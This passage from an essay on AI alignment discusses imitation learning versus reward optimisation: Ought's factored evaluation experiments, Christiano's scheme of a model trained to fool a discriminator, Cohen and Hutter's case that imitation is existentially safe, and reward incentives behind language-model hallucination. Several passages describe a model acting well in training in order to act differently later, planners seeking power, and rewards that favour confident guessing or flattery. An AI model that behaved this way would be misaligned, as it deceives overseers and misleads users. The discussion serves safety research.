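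A KL penalty can limit this drift, but Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it is unreliable if the reference is only a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. Such a model can't be certain what she would do, so it has to give some probability to actions she would never take. Taking an action with a predicted probability of one in a million adds only 13.8 nats to the penalty, which a large reward can outweigh.

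### Dividing the work into small steps

Both approaches need a human who can either demonstrate the task well or judge the results well. For questions too hard for one person, the research organisation Ought proposed *factored cognition*. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes this as breaking the thinking behind a question into small pieces that need little context, so that people can supervise each piece without knowing the whole.

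One of Ought's practice questions was how many cells an adult frog of a certain species has. One person can decide to divide the frog's volume by the volume of a cell, two others can estimate the volumes, and a fourth can do the division. A model that learns to imitate every step can in principle answer new questions the same way. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) calls this *factored generation*, and the 2019 newsletter thread calls it *factored cognition*.

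In *factored evaluation*, people instead divide the work of judging an answer. Given two estimates of the number of cells in a frog, one person might ask someone else which estimate assumes a more plausible volume for the frog. The final verdict becomes a reward, and the model learns to produce answers that people judge to be better, using any method that works.

Ought switched from generation to evaluation in March 2019 for four reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Existing experts and models can supply answers without anyone breaking the task down for them. Factored generation had needed extremely large trees of subquestions. Finally, some agents "can't exactly imitate the demonstrated behavior". A demonstration shows such an agent what to do, but not which of two imperfect attempts is better, so the engineer also needs a way to measure how far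 each attempt is from the demonstration.

Ought's own machine-learning project shows why the measure is hard to supply. The team trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break estimation questions into steps, and its predictions matched the human steps 15% of the time on held-out data. That figure counts only exact matches, so it doesn't separate sensible alternatives from useless predictions, as a judge could.

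### How well divided judging worked

Ought tested factored evaluation on questions about music reviews. A judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between two answers, one from an honest expert and one from an expert trying to mislead. Both experts had read the whole review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a different judge chose between the experts' replies to each one by the same procedure. Nobody could lie about quotations from the text.

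By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges reliably chose the honest answer. Participants didn't develop good strategies for asking questions through play. One tree of 42 subquestions ran for over two months without a verdict, although 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments for it. In a later Ought experiment, participants who each saw only one step of an argument could together distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones.

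Skilled participants also made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began exploring giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote. If each person errs independently 10% of the time, a majority of three errs 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. However, voting doesn't help against arguments that mislead everyone in the same way, and a malicious expert looks for those. Training a model to win would also push it to find them.

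### The 2019 claim about incentives

The newsletter thread generalises this. Some differences between human and machine will probably remain, even with teleoperation. If so, according to the thread, imitating factored cognition gives the machine the wrong incentives, while optimising factored evaluation gives it the right ones.

Suppose the person who estimates the frog's volume in the frog question remembers it from a biology course. A model that lacks the fact and imitates her step will produce a number that looks remembered. A model rewarded for the quality of its estimate could instead work out the volume from the frog's length, although no human demonstrated that step. The judges would give it credit for this step, which a strict imitation objective would penalise.

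The participant who doubted that capacity would be a big obstacle suggested a Wasserstein distance as another remedy, but thought the difficult cases might be those without a good metric, such as written answers. The reply about capacity was that a model of fixed size can't keep up with an amplified agent, whose work grows quickly. Suppose a human consults ten copies of the latest model for every question. The first team does the work of 11 people. If a new model learns to imitate that team, and the human consults ten copies of it, the second team does the work of 111. The sixth team does the work of over 1.1 million.

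The broader claim about incentives doesn't depend on capacity, because missing information or an arm slower than the demonstrator's also makes the copy inexact. The participant who made the claim added that AI will probably be capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk before it can imitate a human exactly. If that is right, a safety argument that requires exact copying can't be used when it is first needed.

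The other half of the claim, that evaluation gives the right incentives, requires judges who rank correctly whatever the policy finds. Ranking correctly is easy for a tower of blocks, but Ought's evidence suggests it is hard for a disputed reading of a text. In a separate discussion, Christiano argued that developers must fix weaknesses in the judge anyway, because a competitive AI system will have to search over many actions for the best-rated one when it is in use, and an amplified team also does a lot of optimising. Another participant replied that a human overseer can adapt each search to the situation, for example by testing fewer candidates where the rating is likely to be flawed, whereas reinforcement learning applies limits the designer fixed in advance. Imitating an overseer who searches carefully may therefore be safer than training a policy to maximise her ratings, even though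 both involve optimisation.

### A demonstrator who adapts to the machine

Christiano proposed having the human and the AI meet halfway, to try to keep the safety of imitation without requiring the AI to copy the human's normal behaviour exactly. Arbital calls the human Hugh, the AI system that learns the task Arthur, and the classifier for telling them apart Eva. Hugh tries to look like Arthur but must always complete the task, while Arthur is rewarded in training only when Eva misclassifies its output as Hugh's.

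Hugh first stacks the blocks in three seconds, and Eva learns to recognise his towers by their speed. He then slows down to ten seconds, a pace Arthur can match. Eva can no longer tell them apart by speed, so she has to rely on whether the tower stands, and Arthur can fool her only by stacking successfully.

Once Arthur is trained, Hugh needs to take part only occasionally. Usually the system carries out Arthur's action immediately. Sometimes it pauses first, and Hugh proposes his own action without seeing Arthur's. Eva receives both and guesses which one is Arthur's. If she is right, she scores 1 and Arthur scores −1, and if she is wrong, the scores are reversed. Arthur chooses every action as if it will be checked this way.

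The safety argument is that only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. Hugh would be very unlikely to take a catastrophic action, so taking one would reveal that the action was Arthur's. Training therefore discourages catastrophic actions if Eva can recognise them. The system can also refuse any action that Eva attributes to Arthur.

The drawback is that training is limited to methods both parties can use, a limit Christiano defines precisely. Training fails if Eva can divide the successful ways of doing the task into two groups, "Hugh" and "Arthur", such that Arthur can't learn any method in the first and Hugh can't learn any in the second. If Hugh can stack blocks slowly, no such division exists, because slow stacking would have to belong to one of the groups and both parties can do it. If Hugh could only stack fast, Eva could put fast stacking in the "Hugh" group and slow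 stacking in the "Arthur" group, and training would fail even though both parties can stack blocks.

AI assistance can widen the overlap. In a video game, Hugh might direct an AI-controlled character with commands such as "move to this point", so that its path doesn't look distinctively human. He also has to understand what Eva is reacting to, either through detailed feedback or by inspecting her model if it is simple enough. And Eva and Arthur need to be roughly equal in ability, which is known to be difficult in adversarial training. Christiano expected that matching the full abilities of a strong AI system would require repeated rounds of assistance, and he was less confident in this than in the simpler approach of having a human approve actions.

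For robots, at least, adapting the demonstrator clearly helps. Takahashi and colleagues' coloured display gave people much the same information as Eva gives Hugh and nearly doubled the robot's successes. But a robot's speed limit is far easier to display than the difference between a human's reasoning and a machine's.

### Would an advanced imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend plain imitation against the most extreme concern, human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI system that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to distinguish from one. They also assume that "an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well".

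The argument can hold even if the copy is imperfect, but only if the copy's errors are unrelated to catastrophe. A system could write worse essays than the human it imitates, or drop more cups, without coming close to seizing control. The calculation with the forward KL divergence shows that a low average error doesn't ensure that all the errors are of this kind, so the argument depends on what kind of errors remain after advanced training.

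Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) describes a dangerous kind of copying error. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. People plan over a limited time and with limited ambition, and the model may learn to plan without those limits. Such a planner might seek power or resources to reach its goal. Krueger was uncertain how much this mattered, and noted that the errors might be harmless or that developers could restrict the model to prevent such planning.

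Cohen and Hutter reply that the recordings rule this planner out. Even very thorough human effort looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure a task succeeds. A model that acted like a human in most contexts and like an unlimited planner in a few would also be a complicated explanation of the whole dataset. If a small change turned the dangerous explanation into a more accurate one, an advanced learning algorithm would probably make that change.

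The dispute depends on whether the recordings can distinguish the two planners, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the learner starts out considering the unlimited planner 1,000 times as plausible as the human-like one, because it is simpler. If the unlimited planner gives each recorded decision half the probability that the human-like one does, ten decisions cancel this advantage, and after 40 the human-like planner is about a billion times as plausible. But if the recordings contain only errands that end within an hour, the two planners may choose the same actions throughout. In that case the data can't distinguish them, for the same reason that recordings in which the arm always lifts after closing can't teach a policy to check its grip. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore strong when the record of human behaviour is large and varied, but weaker when it is narrow.

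In a 2019 discussion, Krueger called a similar reply a very good argument, but pointed out that neural networks don't compare hypotheses so neatly. They may learn to plan in general before they learn the limits of human planning, which would create a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion concerns advanced imitators, so it doesn't cover a network that is still in this period. Engineers can reduce the risk by not letting a half-trained model act, but they have to know when the period is over, and held-out error on ordinary tasks may not show it.

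Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a goal-directed part of the network might imitate well during training in order to act differently later. Another part would have to predict the human's behaviour, and the goal-directed part would only pass the prediction on. "A rock could do that," they write, so they expect training to replace the goal-directed part or put it to better use. They acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive.

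A commenter who accepted the paper's conclusion objected to its first premise, arguing that humans haven't gained total control because they have been unable to, which isn't evidence about what they would do if they could. On this view, an imitator is safe mainly because it is no more powerful than a human. That would be a poor basis for copying amplified teams, which are meant to exceed one person's abilities. A defender of the paper replied that very few people would want extinction even with that power, but this extrapolates to circumstances nobody has been in.

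The paper's argument also covers only pure imitation. In another online debate, a critic argued that a pure imitator couldn't learn new fields over months as people do, and that adding a different way of learning would invalidate the safety argument. His example was a Pac-Man agent that first copies players who are kind to the ghosts, then learns from the score and quickly stops being kind. His opponent hoped for imitators that copy how humans learn, which would avoid a second objective, but agreed that current systems can't do this for long.

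### Copying writers who know more

Language models are a practical test of inexact copying, because developers train them both to imitate written answers and to maximise scores. If a writer knows what year a composer was born but the model imitating the writer's answer never learned it, the model has an imitation gap like the one in the lighthouse task.

Suppose that, given what the model has learned, the composer is equally likely to have been born in any of 20 years. The writers in its training data always give a year. The average penalty is lowest if the model gives each year a 5% probability and never declines to answer. Moving half the probability to "I don't know" would add ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the penalty on every such question. The trained model therefore states a year in the writers' confident style and is wrong 95% of the time. *Hallucination* is the usual term for such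 plausible but false statements.

More accurate probabilities don't remove the problem. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a lower bound that Kalai and Vempala derived in 2024 on how often a calibrated model hallucinates about certain kinds of facts. The model in the composer example is calibrated and gives each year a 5% chance, but a reader who sees only one sampled answer doesn't know that.

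Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether imitation causes this guessing. They started with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and measured how familiar each question was to it. For trivia questions, they sampled 12 answers to each and counted the wrong ones. They then trained copies of the model, varying only the answers to be imitated.

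Two copies of a model learned to answer multiple-choice questions with options A to D. The first trained on correct answers spread evenly over the four letters. In the second's training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached an even split between B and C. When a model can't work out the answer, it apparently falls back on whatever it learned to say for other questions it couldn't answer.

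The trivia experiment tested a remedy by training three copies of a model. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to reply "I don't know" to questions that were unfamiliar to the original model, and it gave that reply more often as new questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" replies, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and it declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. Demonstrations of declining therefore help only if they match what the particular model doesn't know.

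The second copy still learned purely by imitation, but its demonstrations resembled what Hugh would write if he tried to look like a successful Arthur, and they gave an answer only where the model could give it too. Imitation can therefore teach honest uncertainty, but ordinary writers don't demonstrate it because they can't see what the model lacks.

Other controlled studies help explain how the guessing arises. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on invented biographies of 64,000 people and tested them on 16,000 others. The models made up facts about the unknown people, but with less confidence than they had in facts about the known ones, so training could use some information about what a model doesn't know. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) concluded that learning new facts can lead a model to answer wrongly where it previously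 knew the answer. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (2024) lists another cause, similar to compounding error. During use, a model continues from its own earlier words, so one false statement can lead to others.

### Rewards for accuracy and for abstaining

Maximising a rating doesn't automatically work better than imitation, because the result depends on how the reward scores declining to answer. Kang and colleagues compared two rewards, again with everything else the same. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but declining earned −3 under the first and 0 under the second. As questions became less familiar, models trained with the first reward guessed more often, and models trained with the second declined more often.

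The arithmetic explains both results. If the model is right with probability *p* and declining earns *a*, guessing has the higher expected reward when

$$2p-3(1-p)>a,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{3+a}{5}$$

With *a* at −3, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With *a* at 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 60% sure, so a random choice among four letters isn't worthwhile. If *a* were −2, the threshold would be 20% and a random choice would be worthwhile again. If *a* were 1, the model should decline even questions it would get right three times in four. Someone has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, just as someone had to decide how much a slow tower is worth.

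A reward that gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise favours guessing on every question, because its threshold for answering is zero. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites a 2025 argument that modern training and evaluation commonly reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. That argument concerns incentives and does not test the two rewards against each other. Kang and colleagues did compare them, but only with one small model and short questions. Their comparison supports rewarding abstention over rewarding accuracy alone, though it does not show how large the benefit would be in a current assistant.

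User ratings may be worse than either, because many users can't check the answer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that users approve 70% of confident answers, true or false, and 30% of replies that admit ignorance. Confident answers then get higher ratings even when the model has no chance of being right. The GPT-4o update shows that users' approval can reward something other than a good answer, though it isn't a direct test of this case because its documented fault was flattery rather than invented facts.

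For long answers, developers often replace the human rater with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict ratings. It can lack knowledge too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were true. If the unfamiliar examples in training were all true, the reward model tended to accept any unfamiliar answer, and if they were all false, it tended to reject them. Accepting too much did more harm, because the language model then learned to produce claims that the reward model couldn't check. Language models trained with reward models designed to avoid such overestimates wrote more factual biographies and plot summaries than those trained by ordinary imitation or with a standard reward model.

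The two remedies need different information. To write suitable demonstrations, a developer has to find out which questions a particular model can't answer. If she reuses them for a larger model that can answer more, they will teach it to decline questions it could have answered. A reward with a suitable value for declining works regardless of which questions the model can answer, but somebody has to supply the correct answers, or a judge that recognises when it can't determine them.
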